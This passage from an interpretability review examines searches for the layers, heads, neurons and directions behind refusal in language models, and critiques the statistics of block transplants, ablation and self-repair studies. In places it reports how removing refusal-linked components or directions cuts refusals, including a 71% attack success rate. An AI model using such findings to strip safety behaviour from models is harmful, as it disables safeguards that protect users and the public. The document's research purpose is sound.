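| Pair and prompts | 1 block | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | |
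| RealSafe, AdvBench | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | |
| RealSafe, larger set (100) | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 | |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |

They conclude that blocks combine non-monotonically, because the refusal count falls at some point in five of the six original searches and again on the larger set. But sampling noise could account for all seven falls. Four are drops of one refusal, and the largest, from 24 to 19, is about 1.5 standard errors if the two counts are independent.

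Both hybrids answered the same 30 prompts, so their results are not independent, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more sensitive. The evidence for a drop in refusals would be strongest if exactly five prompts changed, all from refusal to an answer. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 1 in 16. Any additional changes that cancelled out would weaken the evidence. The same best-case calculation gives 1 in 8 for the fall from 8 to 4 and 1 in 4 for the fall from 64 to 61.

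Zong and colleagues also measured the noise, without planning to, when they tested the block orders from the three benchmarks on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Once all seven blocks are in place, the hybrid is the same model regardless of order, but it refused 3 prompts in two of the tests and 6 in the other.

Forward selection also tends to exaggerate the peak. At each step it keeps the block with the highest count, which favours counts that are high by chance. There is no such selection at the last step because only one block is left, so a drop at the end is likely even if that block has no effect.

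Results from the larger set fit a plateau better than a fall. Adding the sixth block raised refusals from 54 to 64, and adding the seventh made no clear difference. The model with the full MLP transplant also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 1 for the single block of layers 8 to 11. A block may therefore be worth leaving out even if adding it doesn't reduce refusal of harmful prompts.

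Layers 8 to 11 came first in all seven searches, but never by much. On the larger set they produced 13 refusals, and the next best block produced 11. On SGXSTest they tied with other blocks in both pairs, and the researchers broke the ties by counting safe answers that were not refusals. The consistency is unlikely to be luck alone, but a block that transfers 13 of 100 refusals is far from sufficient.

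The evidence that blocks interact is much stronger than the evidence that they lower refusal. In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt and 1 on AdvBench, while copying them together produced 21 and 17. Both differences are more than five standard errors. As in the log-odds example, each block may push the model towards refusing without being enough on its own to make it refuse.

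In the RealSafe pair, by contrast, the seven blocks produced 47 refusals separately and 27 together on AdvBench, which suggests redundancy. But this interpretation depends on the model refusing none of the prompts without a transplant. The researchers chose prompts it had answered once, with random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, and it might refuse some of them on a second try. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models of similar size 876 harmful prompts with five random seeds each. At a temperature of 0.7, a judge put the answers to 11% to 20% of the prompts, depending on the model, in more than one category.

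If the unaltered model refused 3 of the 30 AdvBench prompts on a second run, the sum of the blocks' separate gains would fall from 47 to 26 and their joint gain from 27 to 24, so the apparent redundancy would almost disappear. The same correction would increase the interaction in the Llama pair.

### Searching the sixteen scores

Zong and colleagues also copied every combination of the MLP weights in layers 8 to 11 of RealSafe. These are their refusal counts for the 30 TwinPrompt prompts:

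| Layers copied | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (by selection) |
| One | 8: **3**; 9: **1**; 10: **2**; 11: **1** |
| Two | 8, 9: **2**; 8, 10: **7**; 8, 11: **4**; 9, 10: **4**; 9, 11: **3**; 10, 11: **4** |
| Three | 8, 9, 10: **4**; 8, 9, 11: **3**; 8, 10, 11: **2**; 9, 10, 11: **6** |
| All four | **7** |

The searches below are new calculations from the published counts. Each count has a standard error of about 2, so the results show how the methods behave on a table like this one and are not findings about RealSafe.

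Three ways of ranking the layers put three different layers first:

| Layer | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from all four | Shapley value | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | **3** | 1 | 19/12 | **0.50** |
| 9 | 1 | **5** | 19/12 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | **31/12** | **0.50** |
| 11 | 1 | 3 | 15/12 | 0.25 |

Layer 8 adds the most refusals by itself, but removing it loses the fewest, because layers 9, 10 and 11 still produce 6 without it. Layer 9 adds only 1 refusal by itself, but the other three layers produce only 2 without it. Layer 8 would therefore rank as the most important layer in a search that adds layers one at a time and the least important in one that removes them.

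Layer 10 is second by both measures and first by Shapley value. Its value combines a gain of 2 alone, gains of 4, 3 and 3 after one other layer, gains of 2, −2 and 3 after two, and a gain of 4 after all three:

$$\phi_{10} = \frac{2}{4} + \frac{4+3+3}{12} + \frac{2-2+3}{12} + \frac{4}{4} = \frac{31}{12}$$

Layers 8 and 9 have the same Shapley value, but layer 8 contributes most when it is added early and layer 9 contributes most when it is added last.

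The Ochiai calculation counts each of the sixteen hybrids as a test, each copied layer as a part that runs in that test, and at least 7 refusals as a failed test. Only two hybrids reach 7, the one with layers 8 and 10 and the one with all four layers. Each layer is present in eight hybrids. Layers 8 and 10 are in both of the hybrids that reach 7 and score $2/\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 0.5$, while layers 9 and 11 are in only one and score 0.25. Unlike the earlier use of Ochiai, this one requires altering the model for every test.

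The set searches also return different sets. The table shows the set each one returns for a target of 7 refusals (the full block's score) and for a target of 6.

| Search | Target of 7 | Target of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | {8, 10} | {8, 10} |
| Backward elimination | all four | {9, 10, 11} |
| ddmin | all four | {9, 10, 11} |
| Smallest set that hits every single-layer blocking set | all four | {9, 10, 11} |
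| Testing every subset | {8, 10} | {8, 10} |

With a target of 7 refusals, backward elimination stops at once because removing any one layer brings the count below 7. The full four-layer block is therefore 1-minimal, even though layers 8 and 10 alone would meet the target. To find that pair, the search would have to remove layers 9 and 11 together, because removing just one of them leaves 2 or 4 refusals.

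ddmin can remove two layers together, but it only tries neighbours. It tests layers 8 and 9, then layers 10 and 11, and neither half works. It then tries single layers and sets of three, and returns the full block after ten tests. Sorting the layers by their separate effects first, as the last section suggested, would change the outcome. The order would begin with layers 8 and 10, so the first half would work and ddmin would finish in three tests.

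Lowering the target by one refusal changes the answer. Layer 8 becomes the only layer the search can remove, so backward elimination and ddmin both discard it and keep the other three. No proper subset of these three reaches 6 refusals, so the set is subset-minimal. It shares only layer 10 with the set forward selection finds. The Ochiai ranking also changes, and layer 10 now ranks first at 0.61 while the other three tie at 0.41.

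Forward selection finds the smallest set both times, although the table meets neither condition for its guarantee. The score is not monotone, since 6 of the 32 ways to add one layer to a set lower the refusal count. The largest drop, from 7 to 2, comes from adding layer 11 to layers 8 and 10. The score also lacks diminishing returns, since layer 9 adds 1 refusal to the empty set, removes 3 when added to layers 8 and 10, and adds 5 when added to layers 8, 10 and 11. The search succeeds because the best single layer happens to belong to the best pair. If the best pair had been layers 9 and 11, the search would have missed that pair.

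The hitting-set method of Hadad and colleagues fails here as it did on the XOR network. With a target of 7, each layer is a blocking set by itself, so the method returns all four layers. Its lower bound is also four, which is wrong because two layers are enough.

### The same layers on other prompts

Layers 8 and 10 are a poor choice for other prompts, producing 0 refusals out of 30 on SGXSTest and 3 on AdvBench. Their pairwise interaction is +2 on TwinPrompt, −6 on SGXSTest and −7 on AdvBench. The Shapley value of layer 10 is 2.58 on TwinPrompt and 2.83 on AdvBench, but −0.67 on SGXSTest, where it is the lowest of the four.

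The usual standard error formula can't measure the uncertainty in the score of 0, because it gives zero whenever no prompt is refused. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other intervals for small samples, including the Wilson interval, which is 0% to 11% for 0 of 30 and 12% to 41% for 7 of 30. The difference between SGXSTest and TwinPrompt is therefore hard to attribute to chance, though layers 8 and 10 stand out partly because their TwinPrompt score was the highest of the six pairs.

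The searches sometimes agree. On AdvBench, where all four layers together produced 10 refusals, forward selection, backward elimination, ddmin and the hitting-set method all find layers 8, 10 and 11 when the target is 10. Only that set and the full block reach the target, so the test is monotone at this threshold.

These four layers may not interact at all. In an additive model, each layer adds a fixed number of refusals regardless of the others. The residuals of the best additive model have a variance of 2.5 for TwinPrompt, 1.7 for SGXSTest and 4.1 for AdvBench. If the counts were independent, sampling noise alone would give about 2.8, 2.3 and 4.0. The additive model therefore fits all three tables about as well as we would expect if it were exactly right, and the disagreements between searches might disappear with more prompts.

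The noise may be smaller than that, because the hybrids answered the same prompts and share some errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that comparing two models question by question can be several times more powerful than comparing their averages. Analysing the individual answers might therefore reveal interactions that the totals cannot show.

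### A case where effects mostly add up

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a larger table with much less noise. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate step "Simba" and the answer "Scar". Copying the activity of 12 selected neurons from a question about the intermediate step usually made the model give that step as its answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for 32 combinations of model and question.

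The sum of the neurons' separate effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than the threshold, which allowed for numerical noise. On average, a subset had slightly less effect than the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

Several differences from the transplants could explain this. The score was a difference of logits, a continuous scale on which effects are more likely to add. Yavuz chose half of the neurons because they had the largest effects alone, so a neuron that matters only in combination was less likely to be included. Naming a character is also a different behaviour from refusing a request. Still, the result shows that altering parts of a language model does not always produce strong interaction.

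Even when effects are additive, there can be more than one minimal subset. If four neurons each contribute 2 and the preferred answer changes at a total of 4, any two of them are enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, Yavuz found two minimal subsets with no neuron in common.

### Estimating interactions among many components

When there are many components, researchers have to estimate interactions from a sample of subsets. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests random subsets and trains a collection of small decision trees to predict their scores. It then calculates the interactions from the trees, without running the model again. It needs about a tenth as many runs as its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025).

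They applied it to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, three layers at a time, with accuracy on multiple-choice history questions as the score. When they used the estimates to decide which heads to remove, the model answered more accurately than when they used an additive model or took the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. An additive ranking of heads may therefore be least reliable there, though this has only been tested on one task, which doesn't involve refusal.

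In their main experiments on words and sentences, Butler and colleagues used up to $8n\log_2 n$ tests for $n$ features. That is about 5,000 tests for the 96 heads in three layers and about 82,000 for all 1,024 heads. This would be feasible if each test scored only the first token, but tests using full answers from Llama 2 7B take an estimated 50 minutes each, so 82,000 of them would take nearly eight years on one processor.

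The trees work well when smaller groups of the components in a large interaction also have noticeable effects. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in a text task and an image task, but they acknowledge that the method does worse without it. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which the output is the XOR of three inputs. If one input is random, the output is random too, whatever the other two are. Some standard pairwise scores are then zero for every pair, although the three inputs together completely determine the output.

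They argue that a single signed number cannot describe such cases, so they report a component's smallest gain, its gain alone and its largest gain. For layer 9 in the TwinPrompt table, these are −3, 1 and 5, a range that the Shapley value of 19/12 does not show. But the smallest and largest of eight noisy gains will be far apart even if the true gain never changes, so this description needs more precise scores than an average does.

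Measuring how one component interacts with a whole set takes fewer tests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures a component's effect twice, once with a chosen set of other components present and once with that set ablated. It proves that the difference equals the sum of all interactions, of every order, between the component and members of the set. In the TwinPrompt table, layer 11 adds 1 refusal alone and removes 5 when layers 8 and 10 are present. The difference of −6 is the sum of its interaction with layer 8 (0), its interaction with layer 10 (+1) and the three-way interaction (−7). The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of candidate components, but the researcher has to choose the set beforehand.

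All of these estimates are limited by noise, because an interaction combines several scores and their errors add up. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces a method for correcting a tree model's errors, and finds that the variance of the correction grows exponentially with the number of components in the interaction. Aghilar and colleagues reduce the noise by using the same random samples for all four scores in a pairwise interaction, so that shared errors tend to cancel. For refusal, this means giving every altered model the same prompts.

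The TwinPrompt counts give a sense of how many prompts a search might need. If the errors in the counts are independent, the interaction between layers 8 and 10 is 2 refusals with a standard error of 3.2, and the four-way interaction is 9 with a standard error of 6.7. Reducing these standard errors to the equivalent of 1 refusal in 30 would take about 300 prompts for the two-layer interaction and 1,350 for the four-way interaction.

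## Redundancy: backup components and spread-out behaviour

Some disagreements between searches would remain even if every score were exact. When either of two heads is enough for refusal, searches can return different heads and all be correct.

### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose heads $a$ and $b$ are both active whenever the model refuses, either one is enough, and the other 1,022 heads have no effect. (Softmax can create the same situation inside a single head by moving attention from one word to another.) Each search then gives a different result:

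| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | no effect for any head |
| Restoring one head at a time to an ablated model | full effect for $a$ and for $b$ |
| Backward elimination, one pass | whichever of the two it tests last |
| ddmin for a sufficient set | whichever comes first in the list |
| ddmin for a blocking set | $\{a, b\}$ |
| Spectrum scores | the same high score for both |

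ddmin keeps the first part that works, so reversing the list would give the other head. Its answer is as small as any sufficient set can be, but nothing in it reveals that the other head would do as well. Spectrum scores find both heads, though they would give the same two scores to an AND pair.

A search can miss a backup component $b$ that becomes active only when component $a$ fails. Gong and colleagues prove that this problem affects every score calculated separately for each component of the intact model, whether from its activity, its gradient or the effect of ablating it alone. A perfectly dormant backup can get exactly the same score as a component that does nothing.

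ddmin can find a dormant backup because it tests models with other heads already missing. But if $b$ comes first in the list, ddmin returns $b$ alone, a head that plays no part in the intact model's refusals. Whether $b$ is "responsible" for refusal then depends on whether the question is about what the model does or what it could do.

Gong and colleagues looked for backups with the conditional measurement from the last section, ranking heads by how much their effects grew after other heads were ablated. They tested this on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had found three heads that copy the right name and eight backups. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. When they first ablated other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%.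 The ranking therefore depends on knowing which heads to ablate first, and single ablations cannot identify those heads in a perfect OR pair.

### Several correct answers

The number of smallest sufficient sets grows quickly with the number of backups. Suppose refusal takes five steps, and each step has its own four heads, any one of which can perform it. A smallest sufficient set has one head per step, so there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ of them, drawn from only 20 heads, and no head belongs to them all. Two searches that each pick one of these sets at random will share 1.25 heads on average, and 24% of the time they will share none.

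There are only five minimal blocking sets, each made up of all four heads for one step. They describe the mechanism much better than any one sufficient set, but they are harder to find because ablating heads one, two or three at a time would never stop refusal.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a trained network has a unique circuit for a given behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every subnetwork. Many computed XOR without error, and one subnetwork could have several interpretations as a series of logic gates, all consistent with its activity. The usual tests of a circuit therefore did not identify a single explanation, even when the researchers could check every candidate.

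They leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a behaviour may need only one set that works. But an auditor who watches one of the 1,024 sets in the example above for damage could raise a false alarm, because the model would still refuse if it lost that entire set.

Real language models show similar ambiguity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The experiment varied how common the tokens were and ran the search three times for each condition. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs with equally common tokens. Connections found for only one frequency group usually helped with the others too. In the four larger models, a core shared by most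 groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search seems to have picked different samples from a pool of interchangeable connections.

Different circuits can also reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from variants of one task can overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples. Two refusal sets found with different prompts could be alternatives or reflect different mechanisms, and comparing their heads would not show which. They are alternatives if each set produces refusal on the other's prompts. If neither does, the model probably refuses the two kinds of request in different ways.

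### How models compensate for an ablation

Redundancy in language models is usually partial. Researchers measure it by comparing a component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's logit, with the change in that logit when the component is ablated. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other changes in the network have made up the remaining 0.3, an effect called self-repair.

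McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied backup behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model answering 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the logit of the likeliest answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that encourages them by randomly switching off parts of a network, but the developers had trained this model without it.

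*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. One attention head lowers the probability of a word that earlier layers are about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and the head lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely. In the name-completion task, this head and a similar one lower the probability of the correct name. Ablating the heads that copy the name leaves these two with less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead attend less to a name that other heads have already copied, so when those other heads are ablated, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

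Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and found that part of the model's compensation for the missing head comes from rescaling, without any other component changing its behaviour. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head amplifies the rest by 2%. The new logit is $14.5 \times 1.02 = 14.79$, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. As a rough guide, they estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

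A few neurons also did much of the compensating for a removed head, but which ones varied with the text. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The amount of repair also varied, and for some heads it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

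Ablation can reverse the ranking of two heads if the model repairs the loss of one more than the other. If one head has a direct effect of 10 and the model repairs 90% of the loss, ablation gives it a score of 1. A head with a direct effect of 3 and no repair would score 3 and rank above it.

### Backups and counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that there is one explanation after all. They had four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened and reversed that signal in steps, instead of deleting it, and measured how later parts of the network responded.

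If a backup switches on only after a failure, its response should stay flat until most of the signal is gone. Most of the later units instead responded in proportion to the change in the signal. Of the 81 units the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights, which work against the signal even in the intact model, and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well. On this view, an ablation releases opposition that was already present rather than recruiting backups.

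The evidence is narrower than the claim because the researchers used only one task and chose units that promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. Such units are probably not typical. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in their study, well below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text, so the mix of mechanisms may depend on the task or on the measure.

Opposition between layers is common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity of their outputs averaged about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The later layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier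 layer's output, so weakening one layer would weaken the correction too.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. With ten heads ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Increased contributions from other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 of this, and the rest came from rescaling and weaker copy suppression. With twenty or more heads ablated, the increased contributions were at least twice as large as the effect of weaker copy suppression. However, they are measured as a net total, which could include weaker opposition from MLP layers as well as backups taking over.

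The difference matters for a component search because a true backup creates a second sufficient set, while a counterweight cannot replace the component it opposes. Suppose a head adds 10 to the refusal score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 4, for a total of 6. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 6, so 40% of its direct effect seems to have been repaired, although no other component has replaced it. Ablating the counterweight raises the score to 10, which makes the score non-monotone.

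The eight heads in the name-completion task do look like true backups. Gong and colleagues found that they added 0.57 to the correct name's lead in the intact model and 1.68 after the three main heads were removed. Heads that had merely stopped opposing the correct name would not have added to its lead. Removing the main heads reduced the lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

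Evidence beyond this task is weaker. Gong and colleagues also measured how much individual heads contributed to repair in twelve tests covering four mechanisms. Their ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of the twelve, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. None of these studies measured self-repair in refusal.

### Searching again after silencing what was found

Li and colleagues designed their search for refusal neurons to account for self-repair. They screened neurons by activity, patched the candidates and 300 control neurons, and then repeated both steps with the confirmed neurons silenced, as described under activation patching.

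The screening used each model's responses to 900 harmful and 900 harmless text requests. For each type of component in each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. They also scored each neuron by the difference between its average activity in the two groups, and kept those whose scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. They limited patching to 500 candidates, starting with the highest-ranked, and used new classifiers and controls in every round.

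Li and colleagues labelled requests by whether the model refused or answered them, to avoid selecting neurons that merely detect a topic. However, every refused request in the comparison is also harmful and every answered request is harmless, so topic detectors can still pass the screening, and only the patching can exclude them.

With 500 tests, a 5% chance of error in each would produce about 25 false discoveries. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

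$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{500},$$

then accepts the first $k$ neurons. If 76 neurons pass, the weakest needs a $p$-value of at most 0.0076, which is an effect about 2.4 standard deviations above the controls' average. If only 7 pass, the weakest needs 0.0007, or about 3.2 standard deviations. A backup found in a late round may therefore need a larger effect than a neuron found in the first.

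The table shows how many neurons each round confirmed, and how far refusal fell on held-out requests when all of a model's confirmed neurons were patched together:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total | Fall in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 | 105 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34 | 10 | 4 | 48 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55 | 26 | 11 | 92 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 | 10 | 13 | 73 | 14.5 |
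| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 30 | 3 | 100 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 | 130 | 9.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60 | 11 | 11 | 82 | 21.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43 | 21 | 13 | 77 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 | 123 | 17.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 | 51 | 29.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute the discovery of more neurons after the first round to self-repair, but some could have been found for a simpler reason. Removing confirmed neurons from the list adds candidates that had ranked just outside the top 500, and borderline neurons that failed against the earlier controls could pass against new ones. Repeating the rounds without silencing any neurons would show how many of the later ones are really backups.

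The search may also have missed some neurons. In four of the ten models, the third round found at least as many as the second. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, the count fell from 76 to 22 to 7.

These falls leave much of the refusal unexplained. After the patch, five of the ten models still refused more than half of a separate set of direct harmful requests. The size of a set also doesn't reliably predict its influence. The two smallest sets, with 48 and 51 neurons, produced the largest falls, while sets of 100 and 130 produced the smallest. In the models with those larger sets, many neurons detectably affect the first token of a refusal, yet the models still mostly refuse without them. This could be because of redundancy, or because some neurons affect only the wording of a refusal.

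### When no small set exists

When the harm was in an image, the same search found almost nothing, as the section on activation patching described. It confirmed no neurons in two models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Gemma-4-31B. The GLM result means little, because the model refused only 5.7% of the prompts used in the search. The Gemma result is more informative, because that model refused most of them.

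Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that groups of neurons matter in Gemma, even though no neuron passed individually. They patched the 123 neurons they had found using text requests, then showed the model harmful images with a neutral question. The refusal rate fell from 89.1% to 62.7%. The image search may not have considered these neurons, or their individual effects may have been too small to distinguish from the controls.

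The neurons found with images did not consistently support refusal elsewhere. In Qwen3-VL-2B, patching all four raised refusal of a different set of harmful images from 56% to 80%.

A behaviour may also have no small sufficient set. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total is at least 500. Any 500 of these neurons form a smallest sufficient set, so there are about $2.7 \times 10^{299}$ such sets. Any 501 form a smallest blocking set. Ablating one neuron lowers the signal by 0.1% and never changes the answer. ddmin would discard half of the neurons in its first test, then run about 2,000 more to confirm that it could discard nothing else. The resulting set would be minimal, but which 500 neurons it contained would depend entirely on their order in the list.

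In such a model, the total is a better description of the behaviour than any list of neurons.

### Refusal as a direction

The residual stream can hold a total of this kind. If $r$ is a direction in the stream (a vector of length 1), the amount of the final stream $x$ along $r$ is

$$r \cdot x = r \cdot x_0 + \sum_i r \cdot o_i,$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $o_i$ is the output of component $i$. Thousands of components can each contribute a little.

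Arditi and colleagues, whose refusal scores appeared in the first section, found that a single direction mediates refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from a model's activity largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Refusal in these models seems to need only one direction, but it could still need many components, because removing a direction cancels the contribution of every component that writes along it, including backups. These results don't show which components those are, or how many could be lost before the signal became too weak.

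Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that there is only one such direction. They found several that each mediate refusal, and whole cones of them. The cone generated by directions $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 r_1 + \cdots + \lambda_k r_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero. With two generators, $0.6r_1 + 0.8r_2$ is in the cone, while $r_1 - r_2$ generally is not. If every direction in the cone mediates refusal, there are infinitely many correct answers to the question of which direction does. Changing the unit from neurons to directions can shrink the description without making it unique.

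They also found that intervening on one direction can change the influence of another at right angles to it, because later layers combine the two nonlinearly. They therefore count directions as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other's influence unchanged. Heads need a similar test, since two heads that share no weights can still back each other up.

To support their claim that refusal of images is more spread out than refusal of text, Li and colleagues removed growing numbers of directions that separate harmful from harmless inputs, at one layer of each model. They concluded that about five directions capture refusal of text, while refusal of images needs at least 50. The table gives the percentage-point change in stock refusal phrases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column subtracts the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

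| Directions removed | Text | Images | Images, random directions | Images, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 20 | −6 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

These results support the conclusion only weakly. For text, the effect levels off after five directions, but at only 5 to 7 points, so nearly all the refusals remain and the results don't show what they depend on. For images, the effect grows with the number of directions mainly because random directions also do more damage. After subtracting the effect of random directions, one direction has about as much effect as 50. In the same model, a single neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on images from the same collection, so the model's refusal of those images seems fairly concentrated.

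In three other models, the effect on images grew by 9 to 35 points when the number of directions rose from five to 50, but those results have no random comparison. The direction experiment did not include Gemma-4-31B, which provides the strongest evidence that refusal can occur without relying on a small set of neurons. Its refusal of images could be spread over many neurons and still depend on a single direction.

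## Checking a reported set

In Li and colleagues' direction experiment, removing even random directions lowered refusal. A fall in refusal is therefore weak evidence that the ablated components are critical for safety until the researcher has ruled out other explanations.

### Random sets of the same size

The basic control is to ablate random sets with the same number of components in each layer as the reported set, because ablation can do more damage at some depths than at others, whatever the components do. If the reported set were itself chosen at random this way, the probability that it would have a larger effect than all of 19 other random sets would be at most 1 in 20.

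The random sets also need the same treatment as the reported one. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) show how much this can matter, using truthfulness instead of refusal. They trained a classifier on each of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca 7B and chose the 16 whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful. They repeated the procedure on 16 random sets of 16 heads, and it often had no noticeable effect.

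But the vectors came from the same activity used to select the heads, so heads that separated the answers badly may also have received bad vectors. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set, changing only the chosen heads. Training restricted to the 16 selected heads did about as well as unrestricted training, and training restricted to a random set often did too. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were just as effective, and none of the five had scored well on the classifier.

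This result applies most directly to methods that involve training, such as learned masks, because training can make use of almost any component. Plain ablation has less freedom to do so. A fair control for a learned mask would run the same optimization on a random pool of components.

### A working model

Large ablations can also stop refusals by leaving the model unable to write coherent text. When Li and colleagues removed 500 directions associated with harmful text, stock refusals fell by 27 points, compared with 12 points when they removed 500 random directions. The selected directions therefore pass the random control, but removing them also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 1,083%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to this general damage and draw no conclusion about safety from it.

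Wei and colleagues found something similar with much smaller removals. They split each weight matrix of Llama 2 7B into as many as 4,096 pieces, called ranks, and ordered them by how much they contributed to the matrix's output on refusals. Removing only the top rank cut average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to 38%, about chance level. A search based only on refusals would put this rank first, although the model evidently needs it for nearly everything. When they instead removed ranks used for refusals but not for ordinary answers, accuracy stayed at 58% and the attack success rate rose to 71%.

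The neurons that Li and colleagues found with text requests pass this check. Patching them changed accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested, and perplexity by at most 7.4% in all ten models.

### The decision to refuse or its usual wording

A working model may stop using its stock refusal phrases but still refuse in other words. Li and colleagues calculated a ratio that helps to detect this by dividing the fall in judged refusals by the fall in stock phrases. A ratio near 1 suggests that the patch changed the decision to refuse, and a ratio near 0 suggests that it changed mostly the wording. The table shows five of the ten models. The first three columns of figures are for 200 harmful prompts from one collection, with the falls in percentage points, and the last column is for 472 harmful requests from other sources.

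| Model | Fall in stock phrases | Fall in judged refusals | Ratio | Ratio, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 | 21.0 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.5 | 15.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
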